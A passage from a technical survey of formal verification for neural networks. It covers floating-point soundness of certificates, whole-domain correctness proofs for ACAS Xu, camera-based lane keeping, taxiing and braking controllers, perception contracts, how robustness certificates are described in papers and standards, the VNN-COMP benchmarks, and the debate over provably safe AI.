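*Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes replacing every number in the certifier's calculation with an interval that contains the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The certifier then reports the lower end of the radius interval, which can't exceed the exact radius. This doesn't by itself account for the order in which the deployed network adds its numbers. For randomized smoothing, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates from the standard method, and proposes a version that is sound in floating-point arithmetic.

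To make a certificate cover the deployed network, the operator can fix the network's precision, rounding and order of operations, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way contain the deployed result for sums, the basic operation in a network, but they didn't build such a verifier. If the order can vary from run to run, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give that result.

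Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which store their values at a limited number of levels and can compute with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order, as long as none grows too large for the hardware, so the verifier can analyse the same network that the operator runs.

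## Proofs of correctness over a whole input domain

A certificate compares a network's answers with one another, so even one with perfect arithmetic doesn't show that the answers are right. Proving that a network reads images correctly takes four things:

- a set of world states in which the network has to work, such as all positions of a camera on a road
- a model of how each state becomes an image, or a set of possible images
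- the right output for each state
- a proof that the network's output is right, within a stated tolerance, for every image that these states can produce

Such a proof establishes verified correctness. The first three items make up the specification, and a mistake in any of them can make a valid proof useless.

### Five inputs with known meanings

Specifications are easiest to write when every input has a meaning. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers have trained small neural networks to replace its very large table of recommendations. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that give its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five recommendations, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

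In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that checks ReLU networks exactly, and applied it to these networks. Under one property, the network must not recommend "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can write this property as a range for each input and a condition on the scores. Without needing labelled examples, the solver then either proves that the condition holds for every combination of values in those ranges or returns a counterexample.

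These properties rule out certain bad recommendations but don't define the best one for every encounter. Each property still covers a whole region of situations, whereas a local certificate covers only small changes to one recorded encounter.

The small number of inputs also helps. Dividing each of the five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes to check. Dividing each pixel of a 32 by 32 grey image in the same way gives 10^1024 boxes.

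### No formula for a pedestrian

A pixel value has no fixed meaning. A brightness of 0.4 in the top-left corner may belong to the sky, a wall or somebody's coat. People can usually tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for deciding this from the pixel values. An engineer therefore can't write down the set of images that a pedestrian detector must handle, or the correct answer for each.

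Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a task that mimics human perception. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the example of an aircraft taxiing by camera, where one would have to define all the pixel arrays that look like a runway. According to them, difficulties of this kind are why verification researchers have mainly worked on adversarial robustness. Local robustness needs only an image, a norm and a radius, so anyone can write it down without saying what the image shows. (The attacks on image classifiers were of course another reason.)

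One way to avoid the problem is to specify the whole system instead of the network. For an emergency braking system, Seshia and colleagues require that the car's distance to any obstacle stay above a set minimum while the car is moving. This condition doesn't refer to pixels or specify what the network must output. In earlier work, the group had derived constraints from such conditions, but used them only to decide where to search for counterexamples.

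Another proposal is to describe a scene by meaningful variables, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and use a renderer to turn the description into an image. The description gives the right answer for the image because it lists any pedestrian in the scene. This works only if the renderer produces the images that a real camera would.

### Tiling the positions of a camera

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, gave a complete proof of this kind for a very simple world. The world contains a straight road with a centreline and two side lines, under a uniformly black sky. A camera at a fixed height can move up to 40 units to either side of the centreline and turn up to 60 degrees either way. If a unit is 5 centimetres, as they suggest, each lane is 2.5 metres wide. A network estimates the camera's offset and angle from a greyscale image of 32 by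 32 pixels.

Their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

1. Divide the camera positions into tiles, each 0.1 units wide and 0.1 degrees high. This gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles.
2. Read the correct outputs off each tile. In a tile with offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, the correct offset lies in that range.
3. Find the range of values that each pixel can take within the tile. As the camera moves, the line of sight through a pixel sweeps over a patch of road, and the darkest and brightest points in that patch give the pixel's range. The ranges for all pixels form a box that contains every image from the tile.
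4. Use an exact solver to find the lowest and highest outputs of the network over the box.
5. Compare the outputs with the correct range. If the network's offset estimates lie between 9.6 and 10.9, the error is at most 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9.

The largest of these error limits holds for every image in the domain. Step 4 uses the same kind of solver as local certificates, but the box comes from a set of camera positions. Those positions also determine the correct answer, so a network that was consistently wrong would fail this check.

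The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors and proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of camera positions, the offset error is at most 2.65 units (13 centimetres). Yang and Rinard sampled positions within each tile and found errors as large as 9.12 units in offset and 4.08 degrees in angle. The true worst offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, which means that the proven limit is fairly tight and that the network is inaccurate at some positions.

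Part of the remaining gap comes from the tiles. Even a perfect network would get an error limit equal to the width of the tile, because the method compares ranges, not individual positions. The boxes also contain images that the camera can't produce. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but increase the number of problems to solve. Very large tiles are also slow, because each problem is harder when the solver can no longer determine in advance which neurons ReLU sets to zero.

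The domain has only two dimensions, so 960,000 boxes are enough to cover it, whereas a low guess for natural photographs is 10^26 or more. Each additional variable multiplies the number of boxes. If the camera's height could also vary, in 100 steps, the same computation would take about two months. With three such variables instead of one, it would take about 1,700 years.

### Images from outside the domain

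The proof applies only to images that the modelled camera can produce, so an operator needs to know whether a new image is one of them. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide this exactly, even for their simple road. Instead, they check whether the image lies in one of the stored boxes, and flag it if it doesn't.

The search only has to check the boxes for about 4% of the tiles. The network's offset error is at most 12.66 units and its angle error at most 7.13 degrees, so only tiles that close to its estimate can match. An image that passes shares a box with at least one image the camera could take, though it may not be such an image itself. The network's outputs for the two images both lie within the output range for that box.

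This check has an advantage over a list of certificates for test images, because the operator learns when the proof doesn't apply. On the road network, however, it would reject almost every real photograph. The model's sky is black, so every box allows only the value 0 in the upper half of the image, and one grey level of sensor noise there would put a photograph outside all the boxes.

In a second study, Yang and Rinard include sensor noise when they verify a classifier that reads 1,024 laser distance measurements and decides whether a sign is a square, a triangle or a circle. The noise is normally distributed and has no upper limit, so they extend each box by five standard deviations in both directions. A noisy input from the tile then lies inside the box with a probability of more than 99.9%. For each tile, the method either proves that the network names the right shape with that probability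 or marks the tile as one where the network may be wrong.

The most important assumption in both studies is that the camera or laser model is exact. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit other problems that have few state variables and a precisely known observation process, but a street with pedestrians has neither.

### A generator in place of the camera

When no exact camera model exists, researchers can train a network to imitate the camera. Katz and colleagues did this for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The controller uses an image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, then steers accordingly. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) report in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to grey images of 8 by 16, which cut the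 input from 216,000 values to only 128.

The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view, and returns an image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs. Each input has a limited range and none are pixels, so the methods for systems like ACAS Xu apply again.

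The proof then covers the aircraft's motion over time. Katz and colleagues divide the aircraft's positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angles that the controller can choose for any image the generator can produce there. The equations of motion are then used to compute which cells the aircraft can reach next with those angles. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps from it leads off the runway. The computed sets of reachable cells are slightly too large, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the aircraft would leave the runway.

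Katz and colleagues report a guarantee that, for all images the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centre within seconds. This is more useful to an airport than a limit on the error in a single image, because a wrong estimate is harmless if the controller corrects it a moment later. The closed-loop proof, which follows the cycle of image, steering and movement, takes such corrections into account.

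The weak point is the generator, which learned from 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Verifiers couldn't handle the original generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it. The proof therefore covers only the images this smaller network can produce, which are two approximations removed from the simulator, and it doesn't extend to rain or another airport. A generator that produces too little variety can make the proof easier, because the controller has fewer images to get wrong. One of the smaller networks they tried showed signs of this problem, known as mode collapse.

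To measure how well the generator covers the real images, Katz and colleagues compute the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. An exact match is unlikely, but local robustness could help. If every real image lay within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, a proof that covered balls of radius r around all generated images would also cover the real ones. However, distances measured on a sample don't give a value of r that holds for every image the camera will take.

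### Emergency braking in 2026

The newest results concern a car that has to stop in front of an obstacle. The controller receives simulated camera images of 32 by 32 pixels, 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues introduced the benchmark, which divides the car's distance and speed into 100 ranges each, giving 10,000 cells. A cell counts as unsafe if a simulation from any state in it leads to a crash. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the following results.

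| Camera model | Verified by | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided | Hours on graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, older generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, older generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, new model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell that the earlier method had left open. They were the first to prove 3,867 cells safe. They settled 2,208 of these by calculating forwards, step by step, which states the car could reach. For another 1,105, they also worked backwards from the crash states, computing which states could lead to a crash in the remaining time and showing that the car couldn't be in any of them. For colour images, 1,825 cells were undecided, including 1,822 that they hadn't yet analysed.

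About a third of the cells are unsafe, but the controller may not be the cause in all of them. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the car starts closer than that at the same speed, no controller could avoid a crash.

The complete result for grey images depends on a poor camera model. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images that the models hadn't trained on, using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images. The older generator scored 0.449 for the grey driving scene, while the small generator for the runway scored 0.849. They observe that generators like the older one get the average brightness right but lose the structure of the scene. It is therefore unclear how much the 6,536 safe cells imply about the car in the simulator, let alone a car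 on a road. Some of the unsafe cells might also be due to unrealistic images, although Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned models of this general kind can carry over to real systems.

Akinwande and colleagues' own model scored 0.713 for grey images and 0.823 for colour. The model also makes the guarantee easier to interpret. The older generator varies its images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers doesn't correspond to any known range of conditions. In the new model, each number stands for a physical quantity such as lighting, so a proof over a range of lighting values covers those lighting conditions, as far as the model renders them correctly. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces, and that they have used only simulated images.

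They also used a simpler network to make verification easier. The benchmark's colour version estimates distance with an attention network, which is hard to bound, and they replaced it with a convolutional one. Within about ten hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one.

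Two other recent approaches use different camera models. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a model that only has to generate images that make the controller respond as it would to the real ones. This avoids wasting effort on irrelevant pixels, but the model returns a single image for each state, so it can't represent changes in lighting or weather. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* composes geometric transformations to map states to images and proves that its bounds are sound. This removes the uncertainty of a learned generator where the geometry is known, but Katz and colleagues point out that an exact geometric map often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes.

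### Contracts for the perception module

Another approach avoids modelling the images. Engineers derive how accurate the perception network has to be from what the rest of the system can tolerate. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the set of estimates the network may return. For example, when a car is 0.40 metres left of the lane's centre, the estimate might have to lie between 0.30 and 0.55 metres.

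Hsieh and colleagues (2021) construct such a contract in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They first learn from data what the network typically returns for each true state, which gives the centre of the permitted set. They then analyse the control program and adjust the set's size and shape so that the system stays safe for every estimate in it. Finally, they replace the network in the program with the contract and check the result with a standard software verification tool, so the proof doesn't include the network or its input pixels.

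The proof shows that the system is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract, but it doesn't show that the network's estimates do. So far, researchers have tested that on data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that the perception software and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof.

Testing can't establish that violations never happen. If 10,000 independent test images all satisfy a contract, we can say with 95% confidence that the network violates it on less than 0.03% of such images. At 20 images a second, a rate of 0.03% would allow a violation about every three minutes. One violation doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and the controller may recover. But the proof no longer applies after a violation.

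A contract does give testers something precise to test, and testing it can reveal dangerous conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, which have 6 and 12 state variables. Its algorithm narrows down the states and conditions under which the system is safe, and can also identify conditions that may make it unsafe, such as a low sun. A certificate at a test image couldn't have revealed that, because it has no variable for the height of the sun.

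Some researchers use the same idea while the system is running. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the contract so that it takes the network's estimate and returns the possible error, which the controller can then allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* infers a set of possible states from the observations and chooses an action for the riskiest one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of the perception errors from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then checks whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate. This check matters because how often each error occurs depends on the environment, whose distribution is unknown.

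### Gains over certificates at test images

| Approach | What the proof covers | Assumption that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu properties | All inputs within stated ranges | The listed properties include everything that safety requires |
| Yang and Rinard | Every image of the modelled road | The real road and camera match the model |
| Katz and colleagues, Akinwande and colleagues | Every image that the generator can produce | The generator can produce whatever the camera will see |
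| Hsieh and colleagues | Every estimate that the contract permits | The network always satisfies the contract |

All four cover a continuous range of situations, without gaps between test cases, and all address what the network or system should do, which local robustness does not. For a task with a few well-understood variables, such as keeping an aircraft on a runway, this makes them much stronger evidence of safety than a set of certificates, if the assumption holds.

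That proviso is hard to check for images. A closed-loop proof can stop applying without warning when fog appears, whereas a certificate computed for a foggy photograph still holds. An operator could add a warning by measuring how far each new image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues compute this distance for their training images.

None of these methods yet works for a general image classifier. The road network estimates two numbers that are part of the state, and the braking system needs only a distance and a speed. For the thousand categories of ImageNet, the set of states would have to include every goldfinch in every pose, setting and light, and someone would have to write or train a renderer that covers all of those states.

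## How certificates are described in papers, standards and safety arguments

People use "formal guarantee" for both a proof over a whole input domain and a certificate for one image. A reader who sees only that phrase may take the certificate as proof that a system is correct or safe. Even papers that define certificates correctly sometimes describe them more loosely in a summary sentence.

### Sound definitions and loose summaries

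Vo and colleagues produced misclassified images with valid certificates, yet they write that a verifier issues a certificate "guaranteeing an input image is not an adversarial example under a predefined threat model". They correctly add in the next sentence that every image in the ball gets the same label.

The looser phrase is true if "adversarial example" is read narrowly, as an image that somebody has moved by at most r to change the classifier's answer. An image with a certified radius of at least r can't be one, because the classifier gives the same answer to every image within r of it, including the original. Only the words "under a predefined threat model" state this restriction, and a reader can easily skip them. In the paper's example, the attacker moved the image farther than the certified radius of the resulting image, so the restriction wasn't met.

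Vo and colleagues write that attacked models "falsely receive robustness certificates", which suggests that the certificates are invalid, although they also explain that their attack doesn't invalidate any certificate. They rightly advise operators to be cautious about using a certificate as a sign that the label is correct, and warn that an image altered to obtain one may not look altered.

A second example comes from *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a defence of the field by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023). They repeat a common reason for preferring certified defences, that "certification ensures that no norm-bounded adversary can successfully attack the model". They immediately add that this guarantee is local, and that the literature often doesn't specify what is guaranteed about the model as a whole.

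Cullen and colleagues, who criticize such wording, are sometimes imprecise themselves. They correctly define a certified radius as a lower limit, but later write that a certificate "only measures the distance to the nearest class-flipping example". That distance can be much larger than the certified radius, as it was in the toy network of the first section. They also say that the certificate of an attacked image gives the distance to the true class, but a third class may be nearer.

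### The charge of security theatre

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They say that a certificate can't tell a clean image from an attacked one, and that the word "guarantee" leads people to assume it can. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals. Critics in that field have complained that some privacy guarantees serve mainly as advertising.

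They also argue that certificates can help attackers. A certified radius of 0.4 tells an attacker that no smaller change will work, so the search can start outside the ball. Their recommendations include the following:

- Give certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.
- Use certificates alongside other controls, such as human checks and automatic screening.
- Report the memory and computing time that each method needs, and how far the work can run in parallel.
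- Test on data that resemble the intended use, and explain what a given radius means for those data.
- Choose the norm to fit the attacker, and extend certificates to other kinds of model.
- Write open code that outsiders can audit, following OpenDP, a shared software project for differential privacy whose contributors check both proofs and code.

Explaining the radius would be easy and useful. For example, an l2 radius of 2 covers a uniform brightening by nine grey levels on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet. Restricting access to the certificates would be less useful. It would help only against attackers who lack a copy of the network, since anyone with a copy can compute the certificates.

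Cullen and colleagues also suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. But an operator who treated every uncertified image as suspicious would often raise false alarms. At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt network classifies 15.8% of ImageNet test images correctly but cannot certify them. The operator would flag all of these, although nobody had tampered with them.

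Users may plausibly trust certificates too much, but there is little evidence that they will. Cullen and colleagues cite studies of how people respond to privacy guarantees, but none of people who rely on certified classifiers. There may be few such people to study, since Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted. To the objection that certificates are still a tool for specialists who know their limits, Cullen and colleagues answer that decisions in industry involve people without that knowledge, who could easily overestimate what a certificate covers.

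### The best case for certificates

The strongest answer to Cullen and colleagues is in a paper that Mangal and colleagues wrote two years earlier. If an attacker starts from a clean, correctly classified image with a certified radius of r, no change of at most r can make the classifier misclassify it, as long as the true label stays the same.

They extend this to a statement about the model as a whole. For any attacker who can move each image by at most ε,

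accuracy on attacked images ≥ certified accuracy at radius ε.

The limit on an attacker given earlier for LipNeXt is an instance of this inequality. The inequality holds if real images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and the true label stays constant within ε of every real image. The proof is that the attacker can't change the classifier's answer or the true label for a certified, correctly classified image, so the answer on the attacked image is still correct.

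In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment on MNIST digits, the second condition failed because the perturbations had changed many of the true labels. The network therefore agreed with people far less often than one would expect from its certified accuracy. The condition is more likely to hold at the much smaller radii used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Mangal and colleagues also defend certificates at run time, using the argument from the section on test-set results: if the check succeeds, an attacker limited to the certified radius hasn't changed the answer. This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' theorem about tampering, because the operator still doesn't know whether there was an attack, only that an attack of limited size made no difference. (Cullen and colleagues cite the paper, though in a passage about the kinds of model that may need protection in future.)

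This defence applies mainly to networks trained for certification. Checking other networks can be too slow for a camera on a vehicle. According to Mangal and colleagues, the best methods could take up to five minutes per image, and on one small network they settled at most 80% of cases.

There is also some evidence that certificates and correctness go together. Calinescu and colleagues (2022), cited by Mangal and colleagues, observed that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on images where they are locally robust. This correlation doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for misclassified images that still receive certificates.

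They also argue that robustness is necessary for what they call conceptual soundness, meaning that a model relies on features a person would accept as reasons. When a meaningless pattern of tiny changes switches a network's label from panda to gibbon, the network is relying on something no person would accept. But their own example shows that robustness isn't enough for conceptual soundness. They imagine a network that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Small pixel changes don't remove an object as big and bright as a tennis ball, so the network could have a large certified radius on that picture and still mislabel it because of the ball.

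### Standards and regulators

In aviation and other regulated industries, certification means that an authority approves a product. This sense and the sense of a mathematical proof can both appear in one document. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that formal guarantees are "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. A proof about one norm ball could be at most one piece of the evidence for an authority's approval.

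ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A buyer who wants to know whether a classifier is accurate in fog needs other evidence as well.

The aviation industry's interest is visible in a benchmark that Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, supplied to the verification competition. Its description cites a report on formal methods that the company published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in April 2023. The description calls the assessment of both "correctness and robustness" a crucial step towards showing that a trained model has no unintended functions. The networks estimate from sensor readings how long an aircraft component will last, and the benchmark tests three kinds of property:

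- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If–then rules: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local because each covers only inputs near one data point. The if–then rules cover whole ranges of inputs and require particular outputs, so they come closer to defining correct behavior. Collins Aerospace evidently treats robustness as one property among several. But the benchmark is the company's own and doesn't establish what EASA would accept.

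General risk management frameworks also leave room for evidence other than certificates. Cullen and colleagues read the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST as requiring continuous monitoring and assessment of many kinds of risk. They also suggest that smaller organizations might satisfy an auditor just by recording their certificates. That would clearly treat certificates as sufficient, but they don't name an organization that has done it.

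A text benchmark in the same competition links certificates to a legal duty. Its proposers note that EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when asked, and they write that developers should back this with firm and, if possible, formal guarantees. The benchmark turns known questions and their rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space and draws a box around each group. A successful proof shows that a small network recognizes every point in the box. No proof covers a wording that falls outside all the boxes, just as no certificate covers a photograph outside the certified balls.

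### What the verification competition tests

The competition compares programs that try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The table sorts the 2026 regular benchmarks by their proposers' descriptions. An instance is one network with one property to check.

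| What the benchmarks test | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of image networks to pixel changes | 8 | 975 |
| Robustness to slanting, camera movement or rewording | 3 | 1,252 |
| A mixture of robustness and other properties | 2 | 182 |
| Other properties, such as safe advice from ACAS Xu | 7 | 622 |
| Artificial problems for testing or comparing verifiers | 3 | 192 |
| Malware classification, with no description of the property | 1 | 150 |

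At least 11 of the 24 benchmarks concern robustness alone, and they contain about two thirds of the instances. The text benchmark accounts for 1,080 of those instances. Local robustness is still the most common property, but verification researchers clearly consider others worth proving too.

According to one benchmark proposal, most existing benchmarks consider only small changes around data samples or a part of the state space. The proposal's own networks act as safety certificates for control systems, and the required property has to hold for every state within fixed bounds. Even the benchmark on camera movement covers very little movement, with examples such as a displacement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

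One results table lists 3,164 instances as verified by the winning program, α,β-CROWN, or 94% of the regular track. The program proved the property in 1,982 of these. In the other 1,182 it found a counterexample, which shows that the property is false. These counts don't measure how often image classifiers are robust, because benchmark proposers choose instances to challenge the programs. The proposers of one CIFAR-10 benchmark discarded images on which an attack succeeded, as well as images that a simple method could certify.

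A certificate from one of these programs also can't always be checked by someone else. A program that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organizers run the network on it, but a program that reports a proof doesn't have to supply the proof. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. SobolBox, an entrant that works by sampling, reported that 204 properties hold, although its author describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

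For 2026, the organizers introduced a new format for writing properties. The old format couldn't express properties that involve running the same network on two inputs, such as global robustness, which compares every pair of neighbouring images. Every benchmark in the regular track now has a version in the new format, which removes one practical obstacle to testing for more than local robustness.

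### The debate on provable AI safety

The dispute over whether developers can prove advanced AI systems safe concerns much larger claims than the stability of an image label. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show with high confidence that their systems are safe. Their framework has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both.

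Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A robustness certificate has a counterpart to each, but the first two are very simple. The world model is a norm ball around one input, and the specification is that the label doesn't change within it. Successful certificates are therefore evidence that verifiers can handle networks of a certain size, but not that anyone can write the realistic world model and specification of safety that the case for guaranteed safe AI depends on.

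In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, Andrew Dickson objects to the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get models and data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. Robustness certificates need only the network, an image and a radius rather than a world model, so his objection doesn't apply to them and their success doesn't answer it.

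In a first reply to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a co-author of the essay "Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects" agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability, so he thought the slow adoption of formal methods in the past was a poor guide to the future.

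The 2026 competition offers some support for the second expectation. A team at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the second-place program, over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for it. AI can evidently make verifiers easier to build. But the people who proposed the benchmarks supplied the properties to be verified, so this doesn't address Dickson's doubts about modelling the world.

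Max Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs. As an example of a feasible proof, he describes a network that learns to add numbers. An automated method extracts the network's algorithm as a computer program, and a proof in the language Dafny establishes that the program adds any numbers correctly. Unlike a robustness certificate, this proof establishes correctness over a whole domain, which is possible because addition has an exact definition. An image class such as "goldfinch" has no such definition, so the example doesn't carry over to a general image classifier.

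Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues the opposing side in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. This objection also does not apply to robustness certificates.

As stated, none of these arguments depends on what robustness certificates have achieved. It would be an overstatement to cite certified image classifiers as proof that AI can be made safe, or spoofed certificates as proof that formal methods fail.

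For narrow vision systems, measurement can partly resolve the disagreement. Dickson asks whether the model of a runway camera or an emergency brake's camera is accurate enough, and researchers can compare the model's images with the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues made this comparison for the braking system, using simulated camera images. The generator used for the only complete set of results did poorly, so Dickson's objection is strong in that case. It is weaker against Akinwande and colleagues' own model, which was more accurate.
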